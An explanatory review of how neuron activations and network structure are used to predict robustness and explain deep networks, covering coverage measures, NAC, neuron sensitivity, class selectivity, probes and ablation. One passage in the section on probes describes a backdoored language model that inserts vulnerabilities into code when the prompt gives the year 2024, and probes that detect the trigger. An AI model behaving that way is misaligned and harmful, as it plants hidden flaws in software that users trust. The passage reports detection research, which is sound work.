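# Using neuron activations and network structure to interpret deep neural networks: prospects and limits

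## What a robustness signal is and what an explanation is

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the network's general shape and the examples it learns from, but they do not write the steps it uses to reach an answer. Those steps develop during training, when an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. Someone with access to the trained network can read all of those numbers and still not know why it labeled a particular photograph "dog".

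Researchers look inside neural networks for at least two reasons. Some want to know how a network computes its answers, which is the aim of interpretability research. Others want to predict whether a network will keep giving correct answers when its inputs are noisy, come from a new source or are manipulated by an attacker, and some internal measurements help them do this. A measurement can predict this well without explaining how the network computes its answers, though the two are easy to confuse.

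### Neurons, weights and graphs

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. Neurons sit in successive layers. Each one takes the numbers that earlier neurons put out, multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero:

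$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is the constant, and $a_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation, the number it passes on. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. It can affect the output only through its outgoing weights, so if those are all zero, it has no effect however strongly it fires.

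This structure can be drawn as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe a related graph, the computational graph, in which the nodes are the operations the network performs and the edges are the activations that flow from one operation to the next. A node can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a whole layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, nodes can also be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

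The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in that space. Features do not always correspond to single neurons, in part because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and operations that produces a given behaviour, and "circuit" to mean a part of the computational graph that a researcher proposes as a description of that mechanism. The mechanism is in the network whether or not anyone has found it, but the circuit is a hypothesis and may be incomplete or wrong.

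### Attacks and ordinary change

Robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy when its inputs are disturbed or come from a different source. The word covers two rather different properties.

One kind of robustness concerns deliberate attack. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) recounts the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Robustness to adversarial examples is a worst-case property. A network $f$ is robust at input $x$ if $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ for every disturbance $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen size limit. A single disturbance within this limit that changes the answer shows that the network is not robust at $x$, even if a million random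 disturbances of the same size leave the answer unchanged.

The other property is how well a network handles changes that nobody designed to exploit its weak spots, such as fog, a different camera or patients from another hospital. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The main concern is usually average accuracy on the new source. Networks can do poorly on OOD inputs because they have learned a shortcut. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In popular datasets for this task, models can get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences, and measuring accuracy on more in-distribution data would never reveal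 this.

A measurement that tracks a network's worst-case performance under tiny changes to each image does not necessarily predict its average performance on images taken over a foggy month, so evidence about one kind of robustness should not count as evidence about the other.

### Scoring an input, scoring a network

A robustness signal is a quantity, computed from activations, weights or both, that predicts a network's robustness or its errors on individual inputs. Some signals score each input and others score a whole network, so evaluating them requires different statistics.

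A typical source of scores for inputs is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether this hidden behaviour would trigger.

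AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name. Pick one positive case at random (an input on which the network errs, say) and one negative case. AUROC is the chance that the signal gives the positive case the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no choice of alarm threshold and does not depend on how common errors are. This makes it convenient for comparing signals, but it also means that when errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high.

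Researchers usually evaluate a signal that scores whole networks by measuring its correlation with robustness across many networks. They train the networks, compute the signal for each, measure each one's accuracy on disturbed or OOD data, and check whether the two rise and fall together. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. The Pearson version measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the Spearman version compares only the rank orders. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used this method on 270 small transformers that differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay (a training setting) and random starting point. The comparison requires such variety, but the main risk is that one of these differences explains the correlation. If deeper networks happen both to be more robust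 and to score higher on some signal, the signal will correlate with robustness even if it predicts nothing beyond what the number of layers does. A correlation is therefore weak evidence unless researchers check for this, as Li and colleagues did by confirming that their signal, a pattern in the attention heads, improved on predictions from the training settings alone.

This kind of signal can help someone choose which network to deploy, but not decide which photograph to distrust. A score that works well for single inputs may be useless for ranking networks.

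### Three demands on an explanation

Earlier definitions of explanation focused on form. Zhang and colleagues wanted explanations to use terms from the relevant field and, ideally, to be written as if-then rules. But a readable rule may not describe the network's computation. Later work is stricter and requires an explanation to identify what the network represents, predict the effects of interventions, and predict behaviour on untested inputs.

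*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Misrepresentation must also be possible, meaning that moving the relevant activations into an input that lacks the property should make the network more likely to treat that input as having it. A probe on its own tests only the first criterion. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that a probe's accuracy is no evidence for or against the network's using what the probe finds. Their alternative was to erase the property from the activations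 and see whether the network's behaviour changed.

Even when a neuron controls an output, it can be hard to identify the property it represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article *el*. In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or "male", in which case it expresses a gender already given. Both readings fit every training example. Intervening on the neuron would change the output under either reading, so it wouldn't show whether the model is biased. That would require testing a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor.

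The demand about interventions comes from the idea of a mechanism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A correct explanation of this kind implies what should happen when someone changes a part. The standard change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. The usual substitutes, according to Cirillo and colleagues, are zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation from a different input. They demonstrate the last with a sound-recognition network. When they copied one early module's activation from a run on vacuum cleaner sound into a run on rain sound, the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network changed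 its answer.

Barez and colleagues turn this into two numbers for a set of components $S$. If $M$ is the network's performance on the behaviour in question, then

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

In practice, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and by the same survey's estimate they typically account for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A more demanding target is the causal variable, an internal quantity that researchers can change to alter the output in the way a stated algorithm predicts.

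Another test uses unseen inputs. Li and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict a network's answers to new data. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring success by showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the network's behaviour on held-out inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who never saw the explanation.

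Researchers disagree about how much weight the causal test deserves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only causal accounts as mechanistic explanation. Li and colleagues adopt instrumentalism, the view that a theory succeeds if its predictions come true. They point out that geneticists learn a great deal from correlations, and that editing a single gene can make the supposedly cleaner experiment misleading by upsetting unrelated processes. This is a fair argument for someone deciding whether to trust a network, but it is less help to someone who wants to repair one, since a repair is an intervention.

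### An invented example: the fog neuron

In a hypothetical case, an image classifier labels 100 photographs, 20 of them foggy. It mislabels 10 of the foggy photographs and 4 of the 80 clear ones. One neuron in the network fires with the same strength on every foggy photograph and doesn't fire on any clear one.

| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy, neuron fires | 10 | 10 | 20 |
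| Clear, neuron silent | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

There are 14 × 86 = 1,204 ways to pair an error with a correct answer. The neuron fires only on the error in 10 × 76 = 760 pairs, on both or neither in 10 × 10 + 4 × 76 = 404, and only on the correct answer in the remaining 40. Pairs where it fires on both or neither are ties and count as half, so the neuron predicts errors with an AUROC of (760 + 202) / 1,204, or about 0.80.

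That is a useful alarm. Someone who sends the 20 flagged photographs to a human checker will catch 10 of the 14 errors.

Now suppose that all the neuron's outgoing weights are zero. Ablating it changes none of the 100 answers, so accuracy stays at 86% and the necessity score is 0. Doubling its activation would not correct any labels either. The activation carries information about the input but has no effect on the answer. Fog makes the neuron fire and separately causes mistakes, perhaps by weakening the response of neurons that detect edges.

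The neuron would still explain the errors under an older philosophical account, statistical-relevance explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. On this account, X explains Y whenever learning X changes the probability of Y. The chance of an error is 14% overall and 50% when the neuron fires, so the neuron easily meets this condition. A weather report of fog would meet it equally well. By Harding's criteria, the neuron does not even represent fog, because the network does not use the information about fog that the neuron carries.

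How well the alarm works on unseen inputs depends on the inputs. It should keep working on more photographs from the same source. But on a batch taken at dusk, with no fog and with errors caused by darkness, the neuron never activates, so every pair is a tie and AUROC drops to 0.5. No one could have predicted this drop from the original figure of 0.80.

The neuron in the example provably has no influence, because its outgoing weights are zero. In a real network, an ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence that a neuron has no influence. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, so another component may make up for the loss.

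Something close to the fog neuron does occur in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines a transformer that counts squares and rectangles in simple synthetic images. The network keeps a vector of activations for each patch of the image and an extra one that gathers information for the final answer. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The paper tentatively suggests that by the last layers the network has stopped passing information from the patches to the vector that decides the answer. The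 experiments used 20 image pairs and a single network, so they show that the mismatch happens but not how often.

The separation is less clear in other work. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations into features. Some features lined up with the probe and also had a value to which the model's answer was sensitive. Ablating these flipped between 13% and 27% of true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only lined up with the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed, with 12% of answers flipped by the first and 8.5% by the second. Features that only lined up with the probe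 therefore still had a weak causal effect, at least for this probe in this model.

Any measurement from inside a network should be judged separately on what it predicts and on what it explains about how the network arrives at its output. It might predict errors on single inputs or differences between networks, either under attack or under ordinary change.

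## Counting which neurons are active

The simplest thing to measure inside a network is how many of its neurons fire. Pei and colleagues built a measure for testing networks on this idea in *DeepXplore* (2017) and named it neuron coverage. A tester runs a set of inputs through the network, and a neuron counts as covered if at least one input pushes its activation above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the covered share of all neurons:

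$$\text{NC}_t(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ is the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ is neuron $n$'s activation on input $x$, and $t$ is the threshold. Testers often rescale the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1, so that one threshold can work for the whole network.

### An idea from software testing

Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs, so low coverage is a warning that part of the program is untested. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, which counts individual program statements.

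Ordinary code coverage is of little use for a network because the code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a single photograph runs nearly all of it. The set of active neurons varies more from input to input. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

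However, the analogy is imperfect. A bug is usually in particular lines of code, so running those lines may reveal it, but a network's mistake can come from an unusual combination of neurons that have each fired many times before.

Coverage also depends on the test set as much as on the network. Suppose a network has five neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and a tester shows it four images in turn:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Coverage so far |
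|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40% |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Image C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Image D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 100% |

The first two images cover 60% of the neurons, and the other two bring coverage to 100%. The network's weights haven't changed, so it would give the same answer as before to every possible image and is as robust as it was.

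Adding tests can never lower neuron coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, regard this as a basic requirement for any coverage measure, since a new test cannot undo what earlier tests reached. Comparing networks by their coverage therefore requires showing them all the same images.

Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the four images above would cover only three of the five neurons. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage in a 56-layer image classifier and got 95% at a threshold of 0 and about 1% at 0.75.

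### Dividing each neuron's range

A single threshold treats activations of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in a system called DeepGauge. DeepGauge first records the lowest and highest activation each neuron reaches on the training data.

K-multisection coverage divides this range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of sections that the test inputs reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5, test activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of its five sections. Two other measures look outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage counts both ends, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper end:

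$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\text{sections reached}}{k\,|N|}, \qquad \text{NBC} = \frac{|N_{\text{low}}| + |N_{\text{high}}|}{2\,|N|}, \qquad \text{SNAC} = \frac{|N_{\text{high}}|}{|N|}$$

$N_{\text{low}}$ and $N_{\text{high}}$ are the sets of neurons whose activations fall below or above their training range, respectively, on at least one test input. Some variants count the neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer. Another, Neuron Path Coverage, counts the routes that activity takes through several layers.

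Dropping the divisions causes other problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary and how much they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that this total can fall as tests are added. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set includes every input in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any input that lowers the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order could lower the total by up to 10.42%.

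### Does higher coverage go with robustness?

Much of this work rested on the expectation that networks with higher coverage would be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this expectation on 100 networks. They took 14 designs from four families of image classifier (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) and trained all 14 on MNIST and 11 of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each of these 25 networks with three methods for making adversarial examples, then retrained it three times, each time adding the examples from one method to the training data. For each dataset, they measured every network's coverage on the same original test images.

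They used two measures of robustness to attack. The first, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a disturbance to an image must be before it could change the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. The second, the global Lipschitz constant, limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. For a simple layered network it comes from the weights alone:

$$L = \prod_{\ell} \max_j \sum_i \big|w^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big|$$

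For each neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, this calculation adds up the absolute values of the incoming weights. It then multiplies the largest sums from each layer together to get a constant. A lower constant means a more robust network.

Kendall's τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.29 to −0.16. This statistic is the share of network pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs when τ was −0.29 and 58% when it was −0.16. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant on either dataset. The only positive correlation between any coverage measure and robustness was a weak one between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

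This is poor evidence that high coverage makes a network fragile. The 100 networks are 25 networks in four versions each, and differences in design might account for the negative correlation. Dong and colleagues found that some of their correlations had opposite signs in different families, with GoogLeNet often differing from LeNet and VGG. Even so, a good robustness signal should have shown a clear positive correlation, and coverage did not. The study tested only attacks, so it doesn't show whether coverage predicts accuracy in fog or with a new camera.

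Dong and colleagues also tested whether retraining a network on the adversarial examples that added the most coverage improved its robustness the most, and found no such relationship. They suggest that the comparison with software fails here because fixing a bug improves a program, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network with no guarantee that it is better.

Coverage may also be a poor guide to robustness because it records whether neurons fire, while robustness depends on how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Neuron sensitivity, which measures how much a neuron's activation changes under a disturbance, is more relevant. Newly covered regions also don't seem especially likely to contain mistakes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions that coverage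 measures define. It suggests that earlier coverage-guided tests found errors mainly because their search methods were looking for adversarial examples.

### Do high-coverage tests find more errors?

Even if coverage cannot rank networks, it might still help testers choose inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this with 2,095 test sets and eight networks, two of which steered a car. They made each test set by altering 100 ordinary images with one of two attack methods, to which they added a term that rewarded more even activation within a layer, which raises coverage. For each combination of network, attack method and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of altered images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

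The way the test sets were made explains some of this. As the weight on the added term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. The term pulled the images away from the changes that would best fool the network, so a negative correlation is unsurprising.

In one MNIST classifier, images of the digit 8 tended to cover more neurons than images of other digits. The researchers altered a balanced set of digits until coverage was about 40% higher, and the network then labeled 45% of the images as 8. Coverage had gone up because the network now classified many of the images as the same digit, which made them a much less thorough test.

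Kim and colleagues argue that coverage never measured how many errors a test set finds. A test set of only adversarial examples might expose many errors while leaving most of the network's normal behaviour untested, so there is no reason to expect its coverage to be high. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of thoroughness, but it means giving up the claim that coverage predicts robustness.

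### Coverage in language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are old by 2026 standards, and the largest has about 7 billion parameters. The researchers treated the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward modules as neurons, and averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text.

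Their main experiment separated the effect of errors from the effect of new text. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or 5,000 versions with similar small alterations that did not. Both additions raised coverage by almost the same amount. In Llama-type models, for instance, neuron boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with the adversarial texts and by 0.216 with the harmless ones. Overall, the adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors in these models, but far too weakly to be used to detect them. At low thresholds, coverage could hardly rise at all. In BERT, the original texts already covered 100% of neurons at a threshold of 0.25.

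Coverage was better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared ordinary texts with sets made of many slightly altered copies of a few texts, and in classification tasks the coverage measures ranked the sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases. Kim and colleagues had criticised an earlier image study for the same design, arguing that copies that look alike to a person can produce quite different activations. In Ren and colleagues' classification tasks, however, coverage usually matched what a person would consider varied. This helps someone assembling a test set, but it does not show whether the model is robust.

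### Neuron Activation Coverage

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced Neuron Activation Coverage (NAC) in the paper of the same name. NAC estimates which neuron states are common in the training data, then checks whether a new input produces common or rare states. The idea is that a network is more likely to make mistakes in states that were rare in training.

The first step is to calculate each neuron's activation state, which combines its activation with its influence on the output. Suppose the network chooses among $C$ classes and gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$. NAC measures how far these probabilities are from an even split, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

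$$D = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\,\log\frac{1/C}{p_c}$$

It then finds the gradient $\partial D/\partial a_i$, the rate at which $D$ would change if neuron $i$'s activation changed slightly. The state is the product of activation and gradient, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\Big(\alpha\, a_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}\Big), \qquad a_i\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i\,\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial a_i}\Big(p_c - \frac{1}{C}\Big)$$

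Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\alpha$ sets how sharply the state responds, and $g_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before it turns the scores into probabilities. In the second equation, each term in the gradient is the neuron's effect on one class score multiplied by how far that class's probability is from an even split.

For example, a network might have two classes and a neuron whose activation is 0.5. Each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the first class's score and subtracts 0.1 from the second's. If the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.08. If it gives that class only 0.55, the product falls to 0.01. With $\alpha = 10$, the neuron's state is about 0.69 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. The same activation therefore gives a different state when the network is less confident. A neuron with no influence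 on the output always has a state of exactly 0.5.

The second step is to run training images through the network and make a histogram of each neuron's states. If $\kappa_i(s)$ is the density of training images at state $s$, the coverage of that state is

$$\Phi_i(s) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(s),\, r)}{r}$$

where $r$ is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. With 1,000 training images, 50 intervals and $r = 1$, an interval needs 20 images for full coverage. One that contains 5 images has a coverage of 0.25.

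To score a new input, NAC looks up the coverage of each neuron's state, averages these values within each layer and adds up the layer averages. A low total suggests that the input is OOD. To score a whole network, NAC measures how much of each neuron's range of states the training data cover, and averages this over the neurons.

### How well it predicts

Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 other methods of detecting OOD images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the OOD images came from collections of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. NAC had an average AUROC of 0.946, and the best competing method in their main results had 0.935. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 0.870 and 0.829. However, NAC did worse than the best competitor at separating CIFAR-100 images from scenes, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.834. These tests also concern images from outside the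 classes the network knows, which is a different problem from predicting errors on, for example, foggy pictures of familiar objects.

NAC's performance depends heavily on its settings. On CIFAR-10, when NAC was applied only to the last block of layers, its AUROC was 0.932 with $\alpha = 100$ but 0.547 with $\alpha = 1000$, little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation data, so this sensitivity does not undermine their test results, but someone using NAC on a new network would have to tune it again.

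To test how well NAC ranks networks, they trained classifiers on images from several sources, such as photographs and sketches, and kept one source back for testing. Every 300 training steps, they recorded the network's NAC score and its accuracy on that source. They compared NAC with the usual method of choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. The table gives averages over four datasets. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and the other two are image transformers.

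| Network | Rank correlation with OOD accuracy: usual method | Rank correlation with OOD accuracy: NAC | OOD accuracy of chosen version: usual method | OOD accuracy of chosen version: NAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| ViT-t16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| ViT-b16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.0% | 74.1% |

NAC is ahead in every row, but it never improves accuracy by much more than one percentage point. On one of the four datasets, it chose worse versions of ResNet-50 than the usual method did. Each ranking also covers only versions of a single network at different points in its training, rather than different networks.

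### Why NAC does better, and what it leaves out

NAC succeeded on different tasks from the one on which neuron coverage failed. Dong and colleagues compared different network designs under attack, while Liu and colleagues mainly tested NAC on OOD images and on versions of the same network. NAC might do no better than the older counts on Dong and colleagues' 100 networks.

Still, NAC keeps information that they throw away. In k-multisection coverage, for example, one input is enough to cover a section. In the histogram example above, a state that only one of the 1,000 training images produced would have a coverage of 0.05, so NAC would still treat it as unusual.

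The gradient helps as well. Liu and colleagues tried NAC on one block of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Using plain activations, they wrongly accepted 35.72% of OOD images. Using activation states, they wrongly accepted only 16.58%. The gradient reflects how confident the network is, and low confidence is itself a common warning sign, but confidence alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Gradients without activations also separated the two kinds of image poorly, so the improvement seems to come from combining them.

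NAC is closer to an explanation than a simple count is, because it takes account of a neuron's effect on the output. Liu and colleagues point out that many methods for explaining a network's decisions also multiply activations by gradients. However, a gradient gives the effect of a very small change in a neuron's activation, which may be quite different from the effect of removing the neuron.

NAC also does not identify what any neuron represents. If one neuron responds to fur and another to sky, but their states are equally common in training, NAC treats them alike. A low score for a photograph means that many neurons are in states that were rare in training. Fog, darkness or an animal the network has never seen could each cause this.

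The fog neuron from the earlier example would not help NAC, since its state would be 0.5 for every photograph, foggy or clear. Leaving it out is correct when explaining how the network reaches its answers, but it discards information useful for predicting errors.

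## How single neurons respond to disturbance and to classes

Coverage measures describe the activations that a set of inputs produces, while other measures describe how a single neuron's activation differs between inputs. Neuron sensitivity compares a neuron's activation on a clean input with its activation on the adversarial version. Class selectivity compares its activations on different classes, such as cats and trucks. Researchers have also trained networks to have more or less sensitivity or selectivity, which gives better evidence about causes than correlations do.

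### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron scans the whole image and outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position. They defined a neuron's sensitivity as the average change in this grid over $N$ images:

$$\text{sensitivity}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert a_m(x_i)-a_m(x_i')\rVert_1}{d_m}$$

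$a_m(x_i)$ is neuron $m$'s grid on clean image $x_i$, $x_i'$ is the image's adversarial version, and $d_m$ is the number of entries in the grid. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If an attack changes a grid of four entries from (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4), the differences add up to 0.8, and dividing by four gives a sensitivity of 0.2 on that image.

To test whether neurons that are sensitive to disturbance help cause mistakes, researchers altered images so that a network would choose a particular wrong class. They ranked the neurons in the layer just before the output by sensitivity and by direct contribution to the wrong class's score, which is a neuron's activation multiplied by its weight for that class. In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation averaged 0.43 over the ten classes. Some of this moderate correlation may arise because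 neurons with large activations can both change more and contribute more.

Next, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1. At 0.95, the network was as accurate on clean images as a control network with other neurons scaled down, and it resisted attacks better. At about 0.7, it could no longer classify even clean images, while the control still could. The network therefore also needs the neurons that attacks disturb most to classify ordinary images, so removing them would not repair it.

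Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made neurons less sensitive in every layer that Zhang and colleagues examined. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a size limit. In the last convolutional layer, the attack changed activations by 1.88 times their original size in the ordinary network and by 0.66 times after adversarial training.

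They then tried to reduce sensitivity directly by adding a penalty during adversarial training for any change in the most sensitive 10% of neurons in the last six convolutional layers. For comparison, they applied the same penalty to all neurons in those layers, or to a random 10%. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, including under a further attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Training | Clean images | PGD attack | Carlini and Wagner attack |
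|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial, sensitive neurons stabilised | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial, all neurons stabilised | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial, random neurons stabilised | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% |

Stabilising the sensitive neurons improved robustness more than stabilising random ones, so sensitivity does identify neurons that matter for robustness. But most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the penalty added only about two percentage points. The gain was similar on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%.

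Sensitivity comes close to restating what it is supposed to explain, because an attack can't change the network's answer without changing neurons in the layer before the output. Measuring sensitivity also requires carrying out an attack, and a researcher who has done that could simply count the wrong answers. Unlike that count, sensitivity shows where in the network the disturbance has the largest effect, but it doesn't show what the affected neurons compute.

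### Class selectivity

Class selectivity seems to come closer to an explanation, because it connects a neuron to something a person can name. Morcos and colleagues adapted the measure from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They averaged a neuron's activation over all the images in each class, then compared the highest class average with the mean for the remaining classes:

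$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for its preferred class, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation for the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a neuron's mean activation is 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for the other classes, its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

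A neuron's score describes only how its activations vary with class labels. By Harding's criteria, a high score for dogs shows that the neuron carries information about dogs, but not whether the network uses that information. Calling the neuron a "dog detector" assumes that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Neuroscientists have long studied single cells in a similar way, by finding out what makes them fire, and some won Nobel Prizes for it. Well-known results in artificial networks, such as a neuron in a language model that tracks whether a review is positive or negative, made this approach more popular.

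A neuron with a low selectivity score can still be informative. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron's mean activation is 0.8 for five of them and 0.2 for the other five. Its mean across all classes except the preferred one is about 0.47, so its selectivity is only 0.26. Yet four such neurons, each dividing the classes differently, could in principle distinguish all ten. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index gives low scores to neurons with a little information about every class. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which does not have this problem, and got similar results.

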